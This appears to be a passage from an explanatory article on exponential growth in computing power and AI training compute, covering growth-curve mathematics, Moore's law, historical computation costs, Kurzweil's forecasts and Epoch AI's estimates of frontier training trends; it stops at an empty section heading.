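# Exponential growth in computing power and machine intelligence, and the spread of AI through society

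## What exponential growth means, and the argument built on it

Developers have multiplied the computing power they put into artificial intelligence year after year for more than a decade, and AI systems have become far more capable over the same period. Many researchers and executives conclude from these trends that the growth is exponential, that it will continue, and that it will spread machines that do mental work into every part of society. This forecast treats several quantities as one, although they may grow at different rates or for different reasons.

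Today's AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. In training, developers run the network on huge amounts of text and other data, and a procedure adjusts the settings step by step to reduce errors. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both stages use compute, the field's word for computing power, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed is its number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, describes a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. By his figures, the largest models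 of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score.

### Growth factors and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y₀ and has a growth factor of g per year, then after t years it stands at

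y(t) = y₀ × gᵗ

The doubling time T is the time at which gᵀ equals 2. Taking logarithms gives T = ln 2 / ln g in years, or 12 × ln 2 / ln g in months. Since 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32, the conversion takes one division. For growth of 5× a year, ln 5 is 1.609, and 8.32 / 1.609 gives a doubling every 5.2 months. The same sum for two slower rates, with the total growth over ten years alongside, shows how far apart these rates lie:

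| Growth per year | ln g | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.609 | 5.2 months | about 9.8 million-fold |
| 2.5× | 0.916 | 9.1 months | about 9,500-fold |
| 1.49× | 0.399 | 20.9 months | about 54-fold |

Conversely, a doubling time of d months gives a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d). In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) convert a doubling every seven months to growth of over 200% a year, or more than a threefold rise. The formula gives 3.28×, which is growth of 228%. These percentages are easy to misread because growth of 200% means tripling, not doubling.

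When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth factor is the product of theirs. Suppose chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and buyers spend 2.5 times as many dollars on them. The computing they buy then grows 3.75-fold a year and doubles every 6.3 months. Much of the confusion about AI's growth rate comes from quoting the rate for one factor in one place and the rate for the product in another.

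On an ordinary chart an exponential hugs the floor and then shoots up, so most of the data are unreadable. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows what happens to the curve:

log y(t) = log y₀ + t × log g

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. A steady growth factor therefore gives a straight line, a higher factor gives a steeper one, and a change in the factor appears as a bend. The logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, a value 20% below the trend sits only a tenth of a step lower, which is easy to miss.

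### Linear, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Not everything that rises quickly rises exponentially. Under linear growth a quantity gains the same amount each year, whatever its size: y(t) = y₀ + at. Exponential growth makes the yearly gain proportional to the size already reached. Logistic growth starts out in the same way but has a ceiling, L, and the gain shrinks as the room below the ceiling runs out:

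y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × g⁻ᵗ)

The result is the S-curve. It dates back to Verhulst in 1838, according to *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak* (2020), and it turns from speeding up to slowing down at exactly half its ceiling. Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the opposite direction. The growth rate itself rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before:

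y(t) = y₀ / (1 − t/T)

Here T is the date at which the formula gives infinity, a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. In the table, each kind of growth starts at 1. The exponential doubles yearly, the logistic curve has the same initial rate and a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 12.

| Year | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2ᵗ | Logistic: 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ) | Hyperbolic: 12 / (12 − t) |
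|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 6 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | infinite |

The hyperbola looks the least dramatic of the four curves for most of the period. It takes six years to double the first time, three years the second and a year and a half the third, and it passes the exponential only about a day before the end.

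The exponential and logistic columns matter most for AI. In year 4, after a sixteenfold rise, they differ by 1.5%. In year 6 they differ by 6%, and an error of that size in the measurements would hide the gap completely. Nor do the early values reveal where the ceiling is: raise it from 1,000 to 10,000 and the logistic value in year 4 moves from 15.8 to 16.0. (Over a really short stretch even the straight line and the exponential merge, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) points out. A tenth of the way through a doubling time the exponential has reached 1.072, and a line with the same starting slope 1.069.)

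Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why more careful fitting does not cure this. The equation behind the logistic curve is

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y′ is the speed of growth and k the initial growth rate. The bracket is the brake. While y is small next to L the bracket is almost 1, and what remains is the equation of a pure exponential. Early data therefore carry plenty of information about k and next to none about L. The trouble gets worse if nobody knows the form of the brake. Sandberg and colleagues construct an S-curve on which the brake stays off entirely until the quantity reaches half its ceiling; below that point even an endless supply of perfect measurements could not tell a low ceiling from a high one.

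Forecasters have misjudged when growth would end. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts put the peak just ahead while production kept rising. A July 2020 study fitted a curve to Covid-19 infections and predicted about 14 million in total, less than a tenth of the number recorded by September 2021. Sandberg and colleagues observe that such fits tend to place the turning point close to the present, whenever they are made. For AI, a straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show that growth has no ceiling, but fitting an S-curve while growth continues is also a poor way to estimate where that ceiling is.

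### The argument in five premises

The forecast about AI is an old one in outline, and Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, on which technical progress speeds itself up, is its best-known ancestor. In its present form it has five premises:

1. The compute behind AI grows exponentially.
2. More compute yields more capability in a regular way.
3. Capability itself grows exponentially.
4. The growth will last.
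5. More capable and cheaper machines spread through society.

Suleyman accepts nearly all of this argument without reservation. He says that training compute for frontier models has grown a trillionfold since 2010, which is roughly 6.3× a year, and that everything else in AI follows from that growth. He says flatly that the trend will continue, and progress with it. The only constraint he concedes is energy, and he responds by pointing to the falling cost of solar power and batteries. He concludes that the cost of cognitive work is approaching zero and that "cognitive abundance" lies ahead. He gives the least support to the fifth premise. He describes teams of AI workers that negotiate contracts and manage logistics, but doesn't explain how firms or public services would come to adopt them.

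In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more guarded version of the argument. They ask how AI might develop from AGI (artificial general intelligence, at about the level of a median human) to ASI (a superintelligence that outperforms large organisations of experts). They affirm the first premise, and estimate that hardware, spending and better algorithms together amount to roughly tenfold growth a year. They are more careful about the second, because the formulas that relate compute to performance have predicted well over a limited range and break down in some cases. They do not assert the third, and say that continued exponential growth in compute may bring linear growth in frontier capability, or exponential growth, "or anything in-between". On the fourth, they think the pace might hold until at least the end of the decade, but also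 that current methods might reach their natural limits by then.

Genewein and colleagues do call one version of the fifth premise highly plausible, and it depends very little on the third. They name it Cognitive Industrialization, and *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also has a section on it. Even if investment in chips stopped growing and frontier models stopped improving, better hardware and more efficient software would still make today's abilities cheaper each year. They project that work costing $1 billion in compute now would cost under $1,000 in a decade. At such prices, automated mental work would become a commodity with standard forms and interchangeable suppliers, much as machine-made goods did in mechanical industrialisation, and large-scale automation would follow. They expect some degree of this even if their estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude or the trends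 last only another five years.

They also list what could hold it back. Many tasks may still need a human and so become the bottleneck. A large share of useful work may require bigger models that use up the savings, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where cheap AI helps both sides. Developers may also use the extra compute for research instead of serving customers. The analogy with factories does not answer these serious qualifications, because it shows what happens once a product is a commodity but not which kinds of mental work can become one.

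### What a sceptic can deny

The premises are separable, and people who call themselves sceptics about exponential AI often reject quite different ones.

The argument is weakest at the step from the second premise to the third. Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That is a regular relation, so the second premise holds. But the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, which is why exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic chart. If compute grows fivefold a year and capability follows its logarithm, capability grows linearly, gaining the same amount every year. Altman's claim therefore contradicts the third premise, at least for intelligence measured this way. He still reaches the explosive conclusion by claiming that the economic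 value of linearly rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He adds that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use. The argument can therefore work without the third premise, but it then needs the premise about value instead, and the post gives no evidence for that premise.

O'Neill and colleagues take the opposite view of capability. They report that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, and conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They add that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Part of their disagreement with Altman is about units. Compute is measured in FLOP, so doubling it has a clear meaning, but capability has no such unit. The same series of models may look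 linear on one scale and exponential on another, and a benchmark score out of 100 cannot keep doubling. Some critics reject exponential growth even on a scale with no upper limit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), for example, fits an S-curve to such data and puts its inflection point in the past.

A sceptic could instead deny the second premise, accepting that compute and capability have both risen but doubting that the first caused the second. Genewein and colleagues offer some support for this doubt. They write that in chess and almost every other serious domain, brute-force search with more compute fails, and the gains come from searching more cleverly. If the doubt is right, capability could still grow exponentially through better algorithms or better data, but chip purchases would be a poor guide to that growth.

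The fourth premise concerns the future, so a sceptic can accept the whole record to date and still reject it. The arithmetic of doubling gives this position some support. Raising a ceiling tenfold leaves room for only about 3.3 more doublings, which take about 17 months at one doubling every 5.2 months. Growth at that pace quickly uses up any fixed stock of money, electricity or data, even one much larger than expected. But a sceptic who is confident that a limit exists still can't infer from that when growth will reach it, which is the same problem that ruined the oil forecasts.

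Someone can also accept the first four premises and deny the fifth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", and Genewein and colleagues treat that outcome as a real possibility even for AGI. Its effects would be profound, but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and societies could adapt to the rate of change. This is the objection that matters against Cognitive Industrialization, which requires today's abilities to keep getting cheaper and organisations to be able to use the abilities that have become cheap. It doesn't require further progress at the frontier, so showing that frontier models are about to stop improving would not refute it.

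## How fast computing has become cheaper

Developers get more compute partly by spending more and partly because each dollar buys more. Records of how much computation a dollar buys go back to the nineteenth century. Moore's law, the usual name for this progress, is strictly a rule about transistors, the tiny electronic switches on a chip. The number of transistors on a chip, the chip's speed and the computation a dollar buys have all grown exponentially for long periods, but at different rates, and the speed of a single processor fell behind the other two about twenty years ago.

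### Transistors, speed and cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, described a doubling every year in the number of components on an integrated circuit. He revised the forecast in 1975. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* gives the revised rate as a doubling every two years, while *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives it as a doubling every 18 months. Over ten years, the first rate produces a 32-fold rise and the second a hundredfold rise. Both rates describe the number of components on a circuit, not its speed or price.

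For decades, smaller transistors made chips faster, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor, capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power use and area both halve, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, without running hotter.

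Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each shrink. At a fixed voltage, the shrink described above doesn't reduce each transistor's power use, so fitting twice as many into the same space doubles the heat. Clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them for extra cores, which are separate processors that work side by side on one chip.

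*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracks the scores of central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in most computers, on an industry benchmark. The benchmark measures both how quickly a machine finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Progress on the first measure slowed around 2005, while progress on the second kept pace until about 2015. Extra processor cores help only when work can be split into pieces that run at the same time. Training a neural network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, which splits up extremely well. Since about 2010, developers have increasingly done this on graphics processing units (GPUs), highly parallel chips first designed to render video. AI could therefore keep benefiting from better hardware after CPU progress on single tasks had slowed.

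### The cost of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured the cost of computation. He collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices and defined one unit of performance as the speed of calculation by hand, which he took to be adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplying them in 80. He measured the performance of the earliest machines mostly by addition time. For computers from the 1940s on, he used formulas that also include factors such as multiplication time and memory. For recent machines he used benchmarks made of whole programs, and he linked each measure to the next. His cost figures include operating costs and a yearly charge for capital, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use.

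By this measure, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006 after inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of the decline came after 1945. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in a contest in Tokyo. Nordhaus's statistical test places the break in the trend in 1944, when electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones, but it cannot distinguish that year from nearby years with much confidence.

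The early data are crude. He considers only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940 to have reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance. The index relies on a long chain of linked measures, but it agrees with a direct test better than one might expect. When a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer, it was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion on the index.

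Coyle and Hampton extended this approach to 2022, with prices for CPUs and for GPUs. Nordhaus gives his rates as natural logarithms, while Coyle and Hampton give theirs as base-10 logarithms labelled "%", so the printed figures are not directly comparable. The table shows both as growth factors for the amount of computation a dollar buys.

| Period | Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
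| 1945–1955 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.57× | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.53× | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.44× | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.24× | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 2.10× | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.84× | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.57× | 1.5 years |
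| 2005–2015 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.23× | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.03× | 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.39× | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.21× | 3.7 years |

Computation per dollar has grown exponentially in the loose sense that its growth has been rapid and compounding, but the growth factor varied between 1.2 and 2.1 even in the decades known for exceptional progress. Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth before 1985. The near-zero growth for CPUs after 2015 is partly a result of averaging four scores. The cost of computation rose on one score, while computation per dollar grew by 6% to 12% a year on the other three. That is still a marked slowdown, and the pandemic's chip shortages came too late to have started it.

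How fast computing became cheaper after 2015 depends on how much of it was done on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton lacked data on this, so they tried several assumptions. The amount of computing a dollar bought grew about 4% a year if GPUs did 5% of the work by 2022, and 21% a year if they did half.

### AI chips since 2023

For the chips that AI developers buy now, the best figures come from the research institute Epoch AI. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 models, and divided by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars. It counts performance in bit-operations per second, meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so that a chip earns no credit simply for working with shorter, less precise numbers. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years,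 with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the institute updated in November 2026, still gives this rate. (The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows much faster, at 2.5× a year, because spending grows as well.)

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, since buyers were mostly paying for the same chip, Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. In the third quarter of 2024, buyers spent $23 billion on the H100 and its close relative, the H200. By the last quarter of 2025, that had dropped to $0.6 billion, and two Blackwell products accounted for nearly four-fifths of all spending. The better of the two delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

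The 49% is based on three years of data and a single change of generation. Its confidence interval reflects how twelve quarterly figures scatter around a line, and cannot allow for a next generation that arrives late or costs more. The estimate also depends on the method. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year, because performance per dollar was flat at first and rose steeply at the end. Profit margins also affect the result, because Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, but Nvidia's at a selling price that includes Nvidia's large margin. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured performance per dollar would jump even if the chips themselves had not improved.

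Comparisons over longer periods give similar rates. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar grew 49% a year over nine years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers, while release prices doubled about every five years. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price gives annual gains per dollar of 41% for 16-bit numbers and 32% for 32-bit numbers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), was lower still, but it used release prices instead of the mix of chips that people actually bought.

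All these figures describe peak arithmetic. In the same Nvidia chips, the size of the memory and the rate at which data can move in and out of it have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Programs limited by the speed of data transfer therefore gain less.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, drew the much bolder conclusion from the twentieth-century data that the growth rate itself was growing exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines on a logarithmic chart and saw a line that curved upwards. He estimated that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. He argued that any one technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one slows. Electromechanical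 calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the curve from three variables: V, the computing power a given sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and t, time. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

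V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential. To get more, Kurzweil adds the resources spent on computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃ × exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ × exp(c₄t) × W

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × exp(c₄t)]

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about how N enters. Dividing the second line by W shows that knowledge grows at the rate c₁c₂N, so if the world doubles its spending on computing, the growth rate doubles, however much people have already discovered. Nothing in the derivation supports this. The appendix shows how sensitive the result is to such assumptions, because if dW/dt is proportional to W², W reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil sets that version aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine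 in a finite world and because the double exponential fits the data.

The fit is doubtful as well. Nordhaus's data show a nearly flat line until the mid-1940s and a steep one afterwards, and a smooth curve drawn through a kinked line will look like steady acceleration. After the kink there is no steady acceleration to be found. The fastest decade in the table ended in 1995, shortly before Kurzweil wrote, and growth was slower in every later period. His own fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

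10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

which implies growth of about 1.8× a year in 2000 and 2.2× in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2023–2025 is 1.49×. Kurzweil does deserve credit for the idea of a handover, since GPUs did carry progress on when CPUs slowed, but the handover did not bring faster growth.

Kurzweil's most quoted forecast was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. In the 2001 essay he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶. At the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Dividing by the length of the numbers in bits gives 8.8 × 10¹³ operations per second at 16 bits and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ at 4 bits. Two years after the forecast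 date, Kurzweil's lower target was still 29 to 114 times what $1,000 could buy.

Inflation has nearly halved the value of $1,000 since 2001, so adjusting for it would nearly halve the gap. Kurzweil also never specified how precise a brain's calculations are, and his projections assumed simple arithmetic suited to neural networks, so the 4-bit figure may be the fairer one. Even so, at 49% growth a year, the average AI chip would reach 10¹⁶ per $1,000 between about 2034 and 2037, or a year and a half sooner after adjusting for inflation, so the milestone Kurzweil forecast looks set to arrive ten to fifteen years late.

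Errors in the brain estimate matter more at the measured rate than on Kurzweil's curve, where he argued that even orders of magnitude shift the date by only a few years. The appendix also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ for a detailed simulation of every connection, which is 1,000 times higher. Achieving that increase would take about nine years under his formula, but 17 at the measured rate. Kurzweil never claimed that the hardware alone would think like a person, and called such hardware necessary but not sufficient.

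### More researchers for every doubling

Kurzweil's assumption about spending has a close counterpart in economics, and there researchers have tested it. In many models of economic growth, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of people doing research, so that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, checked this against several industries, with Moore's law as the leading example. They define research productivity as

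research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

For the growth rate they take a constant 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years expressed as a natural logarithm. For the number of researchers they add up the research budgets of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and divide by the wage of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. If growth were proportional to effort, as in Kurzweil's equation, it should have become 18 times faster. (The match is not exact, because his N is spending on computation and theirs is spending on research.)

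Estimates of the increase in research effort vary widely. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues put it at more than 75-fold. In the later version, it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on how much of each firm's budget counts as chip research, and reaches about 350-fold if only Intel, or Intel and its rival AMD, are included. The highest estimates mean little because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research. But every variant shows a large fall in research productivity. A separate, admittedly crude calculation in the Soft Machines blog post *Eroom’s law strikes again* found that the real research cost of each doubling in processing power has risen by about 18% a year.

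A more basic objection concerns what counts as an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the result follows from treating each idea as a fixed percentage improvement. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose enormously. The yearly gain in transistors was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers, so each was about 64,000 times as productive. This is a fair criticism of the original title, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for a forecast that depends on exponential growth continuing, and keeping it constant took far more researchers.

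The straight line of Moore's law on a logarithmic chart thus depended on a second exponential, in research effort, that doubled about every ten years. A rough calculation from the figures of Bloom and colleagues shows what would happen if that effort stopped growing. Assume that each advance is harder because of the advances already made. An 18-fold fall in productivity, over a period in which density rose about three-million-fold, then means that productivity falls as density to the power of 0.19. With research effort frozen, the growth rate after t years would be

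35% / (1 + 0.067t)

Progress would continue, but no longer exponentially. After 15 years the growth rate would have halved, and density would have risen about 36-fold instead of 180-fold.

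## How fast the computing power used for AI has grown

The amount of computing a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year in recent years. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster, by about 5× a year since 2020, mainly because developers are spending more. The world's stock of AI chips and the budgets of individual laboratories grow at different rates, and writers often confuse these rates.

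### Estimating the compute behind a model

Developers often keep the training compute of their models secret, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The first needs the number of parameters, N, which are the network's adjustable settings, and the number of tokens, D, the word fragments that make up the training text. When a network turns an input into a prediction, each parameter it uses contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

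training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta published the same figure, though it may well have used the same formula.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for this model, which is 1.11 × 10¹¹ seconds, and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is

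1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 16% above the first estimate, though given the reported range of utilisation, the gap could be between 10% and 25%. Interrupted or repeated work could explain some of the gap. The first formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, which requires more computation as the text gets longer.

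Errors are much larger when the developer discloses little. If an outsider's figures for the number of chips and the length of the run are each off by a factor of 1.5, and the figure for utilisation is off by 1.3, all in the same direction, the estimate is off by almost a factor of three. The parameter method can give an estimate several times too high if it counts all of a model's parameters, because many recent models use only a fraction of them for any one token.

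Such errors affect a trend less than they affect a single figure. At 5× a year, a factor of three corresponds to about eight months of growth. If the growth rate is calculated from two models released six years apart and the later estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the result is 4.2× or 6× a year instead of 5×. Fitting a line to many models reduces the effect further if the errors are independent. A mistake that affects every model equally, such as assuming too high a utilisation throughout, shifts the whole line up or down but doesn't change its slope.

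### From a 3.4-month doubling to a 5.2-month one

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gave the first widely quoted trend in 2018. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. Compute had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics cards, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was trained on many specialised chips. Much of that growth came from moving training from researchers' desks to data centres, a one-off change. Another eight years at the same rate would have multiplied compute by about 300 million, whereas eight years at 5× a year would multiply it by about 390,000.

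Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months (1.5× a year), similar to the rate at which hardware improved. In the deep-learning era, it doubled about every six months (4× a year). They dated a third era from late 2015, when companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other systems. Among these very large models, compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

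The slower pace among the largest models either did not last or depended on which models the researchers put in the group. In 2024, *Training compute of frontier AI models* used three times as much data as Epoch AI's previous analysis and put growth at 4× to 5× a year. Growth was similar among notable models in general, the ten largest models at each date, language models, and the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement matters because each group has a different weakness. For example, the result for the ten largest depends on a few uncertain estimates, while the result for notable models depends on someone's judgement of what is notable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate, 4.1× a year, for notable models since 2010.

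Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Along this trend, the compute of the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at 5× a year and would take 6.6 years at 4×. The 4× to 5× range from the earlier work gives a fair idea of how much the growth rate depends on which models are included, though it is not a confidence interval.

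According to published estimates, training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most for any model at that time. Data centres built since then allow far larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If its owner, SpaceXAI, used the whole site for one 100-day training run, at 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, the run would use about 10²⁸ FLOP, some twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. This figure is a limit on what one site can do, and is not evidence that anyone has trained such a model.

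### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Training compute can grow because developers use more chips, use faster chips or train for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6× a year, as did the performance of each chip, so the computing power of these machines grew about 2.5× a year. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000.

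To measure run length, Epoch AI took language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest when they came out. For 38 of these it had an estimate of training time. A line fitted to the logarithm of training time against publication date rises 1.4× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. (Runs can't lengthen indefinitely, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods.)

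These factors multiply, so the fair way to divide up the growth is by their logarithms:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of 5× growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| Faster chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Unexplained | 1.4× | 21% |

The three known factors together give growth of only 3.6× a year. The unexplained 1.4× may be real, since developers could have raised utilisation, moved to shorter numbers that chips process faster, or joined several sites together for one run. It may also come from combining two different samples. The supercomputer data cover only 10% to 20% of existing capacity, and the largest machine at a given date may not have trained the largest model. The share of growth due to longer runs is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at about a third since 2018, compared with a fifth in the table.

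Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. The cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. Since compute has grown 5× a year, the amount a dollar buys has grown about 1.43× a year, which is close to the rates that researchers have measured directly from chip prices. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth and better value for 22%. Over the 5.7 years in which compute grew 10,000-fold, spending on a training run rose about 1,300-fold, and the compute each dollar bought rose nearly eightfold.

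The growth in spending includes the effect of longer training runs, because using the same chips for 1.4 times as long costs roughly 1.4 times as much. The remaining growth of 2.5× a year came from using more chips and more expensive ones. If developers had held their budgets constant since 2020, training compute would have doubled about every 23 months, close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The fivefold annual growth is therefore mostly due to rising investment, and the rate could change as soon as investors or executives decide to spend differently, even if the technology stays the same.

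### The world's stock of AI chips

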